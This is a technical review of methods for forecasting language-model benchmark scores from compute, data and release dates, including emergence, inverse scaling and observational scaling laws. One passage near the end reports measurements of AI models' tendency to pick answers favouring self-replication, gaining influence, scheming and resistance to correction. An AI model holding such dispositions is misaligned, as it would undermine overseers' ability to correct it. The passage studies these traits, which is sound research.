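−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The forecast was off by 1.8 points on average on held-out runs, which included the most over-trained models, at 160 tokens per parameter. Another version covers repeated attempts at a programming problem, where the model succeeds if any of its k programs passes. Developers who set a target score for code therefore have to state the number of attempts. This version was off by 2.8 points on held-out HumanEval results.

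### One recipe, one curve

The version with parameters and tokens lets a developer calculate the model size and training data needed for a target score. With Apple's published coefficients for GSM8K, reaching 50% at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 11 billion parameters and 220 billion tokens, or 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model with 8 billion parameters could reach the same score with about 340 billion tokens and slightly more compute. According to this law, a model with fewer than 3.9 billion parameters could not reach 50% with any amount of text.

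Those numbers are specific to Apple's recipe. The coefficients imply a GSM8K score of about 61% for the largest model in Apple's study. Marin's largest Delphi model used about 2.7 times as much compute and scored 25.9%. The two projects differ in many ways, but the training text is a likely cause of the gap, because Apple drew a tenth of its tokens from a dataset of mathematical reasoning. A developer who used Apple's curve to plan for a score of 50% but trained on Marin's data would miss the target by a wide margin, however precisely the curve fits Apple's models.

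Krajewski and colleagues tested the effect of data by training a second set of models on C4, a collection of web text. Those models stayed at chance on code and mathematics, but on the eight benchmarks where they rose more than 10 points above chance, the same formula fitted well with new coefficients. The shape of the curve therefore seems to hold across datasets, but a developer who changes the data has to train a new ladder of models to find the new coefficients. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* tries to reduce this training by making the data mixture a variable in the law, though each mixture in the fit still requires its own training run.

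The experiments hold the recipe fixed to isolate the effect of scale, so they can't show how a score will change when the developer improves the recipe between the smaller models and the final run, which developers have good reason to do. Apple's models were also all dense, and the team scored them right after pretraining, so its forecasts are for base models, not finished products.

The choice of benchmarks also makes the method look more reliable than it is, because tests on which small models already beat chance have a visible trend. Earlier work cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* found that only a minority of scaling laws for single tasks extrapolate reliably. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* pools models from many developers, which gives an estimate of the best scores attainable with a given budget rather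 than the score that one recipe will produce.

### Forecasting from the start of the same run

A developer can also forecast the final score from the model's own early results once training has begun. Those results are certain to come from the same recipe as the final model, but by then the developer has already chosen the model's size.

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues introduced NeuNeu, a small neural network of about 20 million parameters that forecasts a model's benchmark scores later in training. It takes in the model's scores so far, the amount of training between them, and the probabilities the model gives to each of 256,000 words of held-out text, and it returns a range of likely scores. The team trained it on 144 published pretraining runs, which covered models from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 datasets.

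NeuNeu was given the first 20% of each test run and predicted the remaining 80%. Its average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the sigmoid laws that were given the true loss. NeuNeu's error ranged from 0.5 points on HellaSwag to 5.3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The test runs included models of up to 12 billion parameters from families not included in its training data. The sigmoid laws' error was about four times as large on these models as on new runs of familiar ones.

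About 90% of NeuNeu's improvement came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that takes the history of scores as input. The word-by-word probabilities supplied the remaining 10%, and the average loss added nothing once the network had the scores. This weakens the case for using a single loss figure to target a benchmark score. If two models have the same average loss, the trend in their past scores predicts their final scores far better than the loss does.

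NeuNeu also gives an error band, which a developer aiming for a target score needs as much as the forecast. The band meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%, so it is slightly too narrow, but accurate enough to help decide whether to continue a run.

In May 2026, Patel, Reddy and colleagues took a different approach in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They feed a model a solution written by an expert (in practice, usually a stronger model) and record how well it predicts each token. One such measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. They combine ten measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 candidate "proxy metrics", then choose the one that extrapolates best within the early part of training.

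They tried this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. From the first 80,000 training steps, they forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The proxy forecasts were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

However, no predictor was best on every benchmark. The proxies were within 0.1 points on MMLU but 6.9 points off on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where the compute curve was almost exactly right. The compute curve was off by 12.9 points on CommonsenseQA. A developer can't know beforehand which of these cases a new benchmark will resemble, so the average error understates the risk of aiming for any one score. The test also relies on a single 7-billion-parameter training run.

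Patel and colleagues did use smaller models in another experiment, to choose training data. They ranked 25 datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would score after training on each. Using proxy measurements from models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute, they ordered more than 85% of the pairs of datasets correctly. Matching that accuracy with the small models' benchmark scores would have taken roughly 10,000 times more compute. Such rankings are very useful for improving a model, but a developer can't use them to predict whether it will score 40% or 60%.

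### When the small models score near zero

Most of these methods fail on the hardest benchmarks, because the small models get almost nothing right and a curve of almost any steepness can fit scores near zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and extended it to the model with 32 billion parameters. The forecast was close to 100%, but the actual score was 12%.

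Their remedy is to make the benchmark gradually easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, either cut off partway or with a random share of its words hidden. As more of the solution is shown, accuracy rises smoothly, even for models that score near zero without help. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K.

More hint has much the same effect as more compute, so the team fits one sigmoid to both:

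accuracy = L + (A − L) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

C is the logarithm of compute or of the parameter count, H is the size of the hint, L and A are the lower and upper limits, and the β terms are fitted constants. Another constant keeps the predicted accuracy from falling below a minimum. Setting H to zero for a large model gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

Averaging the forecasts from the two kinds of hint cut the error on the Qwen2.5 example from 88 points to 3. The average beat the ordinary sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons across five model families. Some of that success depends on the two forecasts' errors canceling out. When the team forecast the Delphi models more than tenfold ahead, hiding words produced substantial underestimates, and cutting the solution short produced substantial overestimates.

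A third kind of hint worked better on Delphi. A stronger model that has seen the solution helps choose each token, and the size of the hint sets how much influence the stronger model has. Over nine forecasts, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6.

Van Adrichem and colleagues achieved that accuracy only by training extra copies of the small models from different random starting points and averaging their results. With one copy at each budget, the average error was 10.2 points. Two runs of the same recipe at the same size can evidently differ enough to make a forecast inaccurate, and most ladders have only one run at each size.

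The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem. That is not an obstacle for school mathematics, but it could be one for tests of what a model might do over many hours of independent work.

### What an error in score means in compute

Whether a miss of 2 points is large or small depends on how steep the curve is at the target. As an illustration, take a benchmark whose score S is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, with a slope parameter of 2:

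S = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − x₀)))

Here x is log₁₀ of training compute, and x₀ is the value of x at which the score is 50%. At a score of S, the slope of this curve is 2 × S × (1 − S) per unit of x, or per tenfold increase in compute. At 50%, the slope is 50 points per unit, so a two-point error is equivalent to 0.04 units, or about 10% of compute (10^0.04 ≈ 1.10). At 95%, the slope is only 9.5 points per unit, so the same error is equivalent to 0.21 units, or about 60% of compute.

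The table shows how many times as much compute it takes to score one point above the target as one point below it, on the same illustrative curve.

| Target score | Compute ratio across the 2-point band |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 |
| 25% or 75% | 1.13 |
| 10% or 90% | 1.29 |
| 5% or 95% | 1.63 |
| 2% or 98% | 3.6 |

Real curves can be flatter. On Apple's fitted law for GSM8K, the slope at a score of 50% is about 29 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Even in the middle of the curve, the 5.6-point average miss on that benchmark therefore matches the effect of training with about 35% too little compute or 60% too much.

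The middle of the curve is still the best place to aim. Apple's results suggest that a developer will typically land within 2 or 3 points of a chosen score there, and within about 6 on a task with many steps such as GSM8K. This assumes that several models in the ladder already score at least 5 points above chance, that the target model needs at most six or seven times the compute of the largest model in the ladder, and that the recipe stays the same. Scores in this range also separate models well, so reaching the target is evidence of how capable the model is.

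Near the ceiling, a developer may easily hit a target score without having much control over how strong the model is. On the illustrative curve, a model at 95% would gain only about 2 points from 80% more compute, so a limit of 97% would allow a much stronger model than a limit of 95%. The ceiling is also uncertain. Under Apple's main law, a large enough model can reach 100%. Because benchmarks contain ambiguous and wrongly labelled questions, the team also offers a variant with a lower maximum.

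A score near the floor is a poor guide to how much the score will rise with more compute. On the illustrative curve, a model at 5% would reach 28% with ten times the compute. A developer that wants a model to stay below 5% on some test can train it with much less compute than the amount at which it expects scores to start rising, but an ordinary fit to near-zero scores can't locate that point. Forecasts that use hints can come within a few points of the actual score on the benchmarks tried so far, but at 5%, an error of even 2 points leaves the compute uncertain by more than half.

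## Sudden gains, plateaus and reversals on single tasks

Forecasts of a benchmark score are most accurate where the score is already rising. On many single tasks, scores stay flat over a wide range of model sizes and then jump, and on some they fall as models grow. Researchers disagree about how much of this reflects real changes in the models and how much comes from the scoring method. The answer matters to a developer aiming for a chosen level of performance, because a model slightly larger than planned might have an ability that was undetectable in smaller ones.

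### Abilities that appear only in large models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a plot of score against compute, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
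|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Gains from chain of thought on mathematics word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

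The Word in Context benchmark shows that a plateau can be misleading. GPT-3 scored at chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design, rose well above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how the model is built and trained. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not. Fine-tuning on written instructions at first seemed to help only models of about 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from one with 11 billion. A developer therefore can't rule out an ability by staying below the size at which it appeared in someone else's model.

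### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a correct answer needs L steps, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the chance of getting all ten right from about 11% to about 60%. The average number of wrong steps falls from 2 to 0.5.

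The table extends this to a made-up family of models in which the loss on each step halves with every tenfold increase in parameters. The probability of getting a step right is e^(−loss).

| Parameters | Loss per step | Chance of getting a step right | Average wrong steps out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
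| 10 billion | 0.20 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The loss follows an exact power law, but the last column looks like an ability that the small models lack and the large ones have. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because the smallest model solves only about one problem in 3,000 and would almost always score zero on a test of 100.

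Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct them. When they added enough test problems, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined emergent abilities that others had identified by hand on BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under two metrics, one that requires the output to match the answer exactly and one that marks a multiple-choice answer right or wrong. The paper also created a jump on purpose by requiring small image classifiers to recognise several handwritten digits in a row to score at all. The classifiers had improved gradually at recognising digits, but under this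 rule they seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

This is strong evidence that the scoring method causes many of the published jumps, but it doesn't show that scoring causes all of them. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" says explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### When only the whole task counts

In practice, often only complete success matters. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't arrive. If a ten-step task is dangerous, the rise from 11% to 60% is a real increase in danger, even though the model's skill at each step improved gradually.

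Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the metric critique fully refuted emergence. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the choice of metric explained emergence and found that explanation incomplete. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell while scores were still near chance, as the critique would predict. But they could not use that loss to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

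A developer could try to get round this by measuring success on each step and using it to calculate success on the whole task. But this calculation assumes that mistakes on different steps are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge is false. Under that assumption, a model that gets 80% of steps right on average would complete a ten-step task about 11% of the time. The actual rate could be as high as 80% if all the mistakes fall in the same fifth of attempts, or zero if every attempt contains exactly two mistakes. The developer would therefore have to find out how mistakes cluster and whether that changes as models grow.

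Van Adrichem and colleagues avoid this calculation by giving small models hints that make the whole task easier, then scoring it in the usual way. Across all the model families and benchmarks they tried, their forecasts for the largest model missed by a median of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law, which suggests that many apparent jumps are predictable.

### The wrong answers on a multiple-choice test

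Multiple-choice questions can also produce jumps, although the model only has to pick one option. As Schaeffer and colleagues found in their 2024 study of these tests, the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one, because of how the software calculates it:

1. Take the probability that the model gives to each option.
2. Ignore everything else the model might have written, and rescale the options' probabilities so that they add up to 1.
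3. Count the question as correct if the right option has the highest probability.

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is correct. If it gives 0.5 to one wrong option, the model is wrong. The loss on the right answer is 0.92 in both cases.

Once the answer options' probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, a right answer with a probability above 0.5 is always the model's choice. Below 0.5, its probability gives little indication of whether the model will be correct. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this problem, because there is no reason for the effects of probability shifts between wrong options to cancel out. Each shift's effect on the score depends on whether either option was close to overtaking the right answer.

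A good forecast would need to predict the probability the model assigns to every wrong option on every question. This may be possible, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

A metric can remove sudden jumps and still leave scores hard to predict. In the 2023 paper, switching to the Brier score, which scores the probabilities a model assigns rather than only whether its answer is right, made LaMDA's sudden gains disappear. But in the 2024 study, the Brier score followed compute much less closely than the probability of the right answer did, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

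### Scores that fall as models grow

The trend can also run in the wrong direction. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, held a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, after testing them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. They suggest four causes:

- Larger models rely more on text they have memorised. When the task was to repeat a sentence containing a spelling mistake, they corrected the mistake more often.
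- Models imitate faults in human writing, such as errors in logic.
- The task resembles an easier one. If someone adds "not" to a question, a model may answer the original question.
- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In one task, the example bets that were worth taking all happened to win, and the model then had to judge a good bet that lost.

Larger models soon reversed many of these trends. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM on the 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with scale on only four tasks. On six they fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout.

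A tentative explanation is that small models can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it. Medium-sized models learn the easier task and give its answer, which lowers their score, and large models learn to ignore it. The recovery was often only partial, since on several of the six tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest. Adding a single worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on all four remaining tasks.

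Reversals also occur on ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, a 2026 study, found 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models with at most 10 billion parameters consistently beat models with at least 70 billion. On those problems, the small models averaged 66.1% and the large ones 41.5%. The size of that gap is not very informative, because the researchers selected problems on which small models did better. But the reversals occurred on 7.7% of the problems, which is enough to show that smaller models are not uniformly weaker than larger ones.

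### Forty-six tasks, six patterns

How common are irregular curves? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a set of training runs that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024. They looked for a simple relationship between the pretraining loss x and the score y:

y = a × e^(cx) + b

A task that follows this formula gives a straight line when one plots the score against e^(cx), and a straight line is easy to extend. They found that 18 of the tasks, or 39%, fitted it closely. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

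| Pattern | What happens to the score as models improve |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear trend |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then rises along an S-curve |

The 39% is the share of tasks on which this particular formula works, which isn't quite the share that anyone could predict. An S-curve, for example, describes the breakthrough tasks well, but it is of little use to a developer whose models are all still on the flat part of the curve.

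Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion about which training data is better. They compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared much better when it was measured on a set of programming languages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on the programming languages.

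The details of the test can change the curve too. Magnusson and colleagues had trained other models and tested them on ten of the same tasks. To compare the two projects, Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the loss on C4 of 200 checkpoints from these models. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction with scale in the first project but rose cleanly in the second, which used a different number of answer options as well as different architectures and prompts. BoolQ showed a trend only in the first project, because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

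Two projects are a small sample, and both trained fairly small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better methods may make more tasks predictable. But a developer can't assume that a published curve will hold for its own models, even on a benchmark with the same name.

### Why other studies find smooth curves

These results and the Apple team's forecasts, which missed by about 2 points on average over twelve benchmarks, seem to conflict largely because the groups measured different things.

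According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gadre's team found that single tasks can be hard to predict but that the average over dozens of them follows a clearer trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho used the same runs to show how irregular the single tasks are, which is consistent with that finding. If 46 tasks each had independent random errors of 5 points, the error in their average would be about 0.7 points. Averaging also hides real changes, since a gain on one task can offset a loss on another.

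*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, leaves out runs that scored close to chance and keeps the training data fixed, so its results cover the part of the curve where prediction is easiest. It notes that tests with a pass mark can still show steps or reversals.

Even the wording of a question can make a curve smooth or erratic. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compared three ways of asking the multiple-choice questions in MMLU:

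| What the model assigns a probability to | Variation in loss explained by scale | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The letter of an option | 28% | 82.0% |
| The text of an option, with no list of options shown | 68% | 57.7% |
| The letter and text together, with the options listed | 61% | 81.3% |

The third format keeps nearly all the accuracy of the first and most of the predictability of the second. Using it, they found that performance on MMLU, one of the original examples of emergence, improves smoothly with compute. They believe choices like this explain most of the disagreement between studies.

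That is probably too optimistic. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the later evidence, concludes that a careful choice of metric reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. It also cites a finding that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across different sizes, architectures and tokenisers as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Developers can therefore forecast best with a fixed dataset, a well-chosen prompt and an average over many tasks, but such a forecast is the least informative about any single ability.

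### How a smooth total can have abrupt parts

Scoring is one way to get a jump from a smooth curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a way to get a smooth curve from many jumps. They suppose that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that it either has a given piece or lacks it. It learns the most useful ones first. If k is a skill's rank by frequency of use, the share of text that needs it is proportional to

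k^(−(α+1))

A model that has learned the first n skills has a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α). If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the reducible loss falls as a power law in size. The model learns each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that the overall loss curve looks smooth.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask made up about a third of the inputs and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. As the size of the network or the amount of data increased, the average loss followed a power law, while the network went from failing to solving each subtask at a different threshold.

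Average loss gives little warning of a sudden gain on one subtask. When a network that has learned the first 99 subtasks learns the hundredth, its accuracy on that subtask rises from 50% to nearly 100%, but its average loss falls by less than 1%. If real models work the same way, a developer could hit a loss target almost exactly and still not know whether the model had a particular rare skill.

Real language models fit this picture only partly. Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a series of open models, and found that the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, while on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting the latter takes several skills, but acknowledge that learning may simply be gradual. They had only one run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

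Later theoretical work gives the model mixed support. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model accurately predicts how fast loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power-law distribution of subtasks from assumptions about the data, but suggests that networks learn many subtasks gradually and in parallel.

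There is better evidence that some abilities appear abruptly, and partly by chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that among Pythia models of the same size, the random starting point affects whether an ability appears, and the training step at which it appears is also random. In some cases the researchers brought out an ability early by intervening on a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. This suggests that a small internal change can be enough to produce an ability that a model doesn't yet show.

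Sudden gains are a problem for a developer who plans to stop training at a chosen loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if a little more training can produce a new ability, tests on an intermediate checkpoint give limited assurance about the final model. The developer needs to repeat the tests after the last phase of training, even if the loss has barely changed.

### Different abilities at the same scale

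Abilities can also drift apart without any jumps. Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, at matched compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. They then compared how fast the error fell on different kinds of text. For two kinds, the ratio of the errors is

G = γ × F^Δβ

Here F is training compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. As models grow, the kind of text in the numerator catches up if Δβ is negative and falls further behind if it is positive.

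Performance on the academic subjects in MMLU mostly converged as the models scaled. On one dataset, the humanities started 29% behind science and mathematics and ended within 5%. Performance on different varieties of English did not converge. On the same dataset, the models started out about equally good at Nigerian and Singaporean English, but at 10²⁰ FLOP they were about 5% worse at Nigerian English than at American English and only about 2% worse at Singaporean English.

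Adding parameters changed the gaps between varieties, while adding training text to a model of fixed size improved every variety by about the same proportion. Two models with the same overall loss can therefore have different strengths if one has more parameters and the other was trained on more text.

Held and colleagues also measured attitudes related to AI risk, using 154 sets of questions that Anthropic had published. They recorded the average probability that each model gave to the risky answer. Answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely with compute on all three datasets. Answers that showed scheming or resistance to human correction mostly stayed flat or became less likely:

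| Training data | Change in scheming per tenfold compute (points) | Change in resistance to correction per tenfold compute (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 | −0.39 |

These changes are tiny, and the models are very small by current standards. Choosing a risky answer is also different from being able or inclined to act on it, and post-training could change the answers completely. The results are therefore weak evidence about how dangerous a large model would be. They are better evidence that risk-related traits don't all rise together, since the same models' answers shifted in different directions on different questions.

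Training a model to a chosen loss or average score therefore does not determine its level on each ability. Those levels also depend on the training data, the balance between parameter count and the amount of training text, and sometimes the random starting point. A developer that wants to keep a particular ability below a limit has to test for that ability directly.

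## Comparisons across released models

Most of the curves so far come from models that researchers trained to fit a curve. Hundreds of models with published scores already exist, and comparing them takes very little compute. Such comparisons also cover many training recipes and several years, which a single training ladder can't. But they are hard to interpret because models from different developers differ in much more than size.

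### A few factors behind many scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compares the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. One combination of the scores, roughly a weighted average of all eight, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding a second combination, which emphasises reasoning, and a third, which emphasises programming, brings the total to about 97%.

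Their law has two parts:

factor = θ × log C + ν

score = σ(β₁ × factor₁ + β₂ × factor₂ + β₃ × factor₃ + α)

C is training compute and σ is the S-curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each family has its own θ and ν. The β terms and α depend on the benchmark, not the family, so families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into the three factors.

Within each family, a straight line against log compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the general factor, but the slopes differed a great deal. A tenfold increase in compute raised the factor by about 0.53 in Meta's Llama 2 family and by about 0.14 in the company's older OPT family.

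To test the law, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. The typical error on unscrambling words, one of the "emergent" tasks, was about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for a curve based on compute alone. For two-digit multiplication, they fitted the law to even weaker models, and the typical error was 11 points, compared with 33 for the compute curve.

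This is good evidence that a model's scores on simple tests predict its scores on harder ones. It is less useful for choosing a level in advance, because the factors come from testing a finished model. A developer with a new recipe would still need to train a ladder of models to find θ and ν.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, reduce the number of unknowns. In their model, each skill is the sum of a family effect and an effect of observable features such as size and training tokens:

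skill = family effect + b₁ × size + b₂ × tokens

The family effect can vary between families, but b₁ and b₂ are the same for all of them. Better recipes therefore start higher and improve at the same rate. This seems to contradict the very different slopes in the earlier study, but the difference in scale may explain part of the disagreement. Ruan's factors are averages of raw scores, which barely change in weak families that are still close to guessing. Cai's analysis uses a scale that allows for guessing.

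Cai and colleagues found that, across hundreds of models and 12 benchmarks, a separate pattern for each skill described the data better than one overall law. Their method also gives a range of likely scores for an untested model.

### The score attainable with a given budget

A team at Harvard and Stanford took up a question closer to a developer's own in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Given the compute that went into pretraining, how high can a model score after post-training? The team combined about 5,000 existing results with tests of its own on 2,400 more open models, covering releases from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, it fitted a curve that 98% of models at any level of compute should fall below:

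q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + bz)

Here z is log₁₀ of pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the cloud of points. At 10²⁴ FLOP the curves give these scores:

| Benchmark | Task | Attainable score | Did the curve hold for later models? |
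|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% | Mostly |
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | No, it rose |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps over long texts | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |

These are attainable scores, which are higher than the scores a developer should expect. Only about one model in fifty should beat them, so a developer who trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and counts on 54% in mathematics will probably fall short. The curve is more useful to a developer who wants to stay below some score, because it shows roughly how much compute even the best recipes of the period needed to reach it.

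To test whether such a cap lasts, the team divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. However, a fall from 98% to 96% would mean that twice as many models as intended were beating the curve, so this margin is looser than it sounds. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points on average across the six benchmarks, against 2.2 for the S-curve, so including compute helps, but by less than one might expect.

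The older curves still worked as upper limits on most tasks, but not on mathematics. On MATH Level 5, too many newer models beat the old curve, and the extra models the team tested, which ran to March 2026, confirmed this. The gains in mathematics came mainly at the high-compute end.

The effect of post-training also varied by task. Pretrained models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. A compute cap is therefore a better guide to how much a model can know than to how well it can do mathematics after further training. Testing a well-chosen selection of models gave nearly the same curves at about 20% of the full cost, so the curves can be kept current without testing every model.

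### Forecasts by date instead of compute

All of this requires knowing how much compute a model used, and leading developers have mostly stopped publishing that figure. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) therefore tried forecasting the best available score from release dates. They compared six methods on 38 past models. The best method used release date to predict a general factor like Ruan's, then used that factor to predict the benchmark score, with a typical error of 8.2 points. The second best used Elo ratings, which come from people voting between two models' answers, instead of the general factor, and had an error of 9.5 points. The three methods that started from compute had errors of 10.5 to 19.7 points. Release date probably worked better because it reflects improvements in recipes as well as growth in compute.

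They then used the Elo method to forecast how AI agents would perform in January 2026:

| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where an expert scores 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The best SWE-bench Verified score that a leading developer had reported by then was about 81%, which Anthropic announced for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast for the best set-up was about 6 points too high, a respectable result for a forecast made almost a year ahead. The direction of the error is a little surprising, since Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too cautious because it left out the new reasoning models.

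The choice of agent program changed the score by much more than the forecasting error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent program used for the forecast and 62.2% with the best public one. A developer can use a forecast based on date to estimate what level the field will probably reach, but not to decide how large a model to train.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

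Comparing models over several years runs into another problem, which is that benchmarks wear out. Early models all score near zero on a hard test, and later ones all score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams:

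expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ECI − difficulty)))

A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

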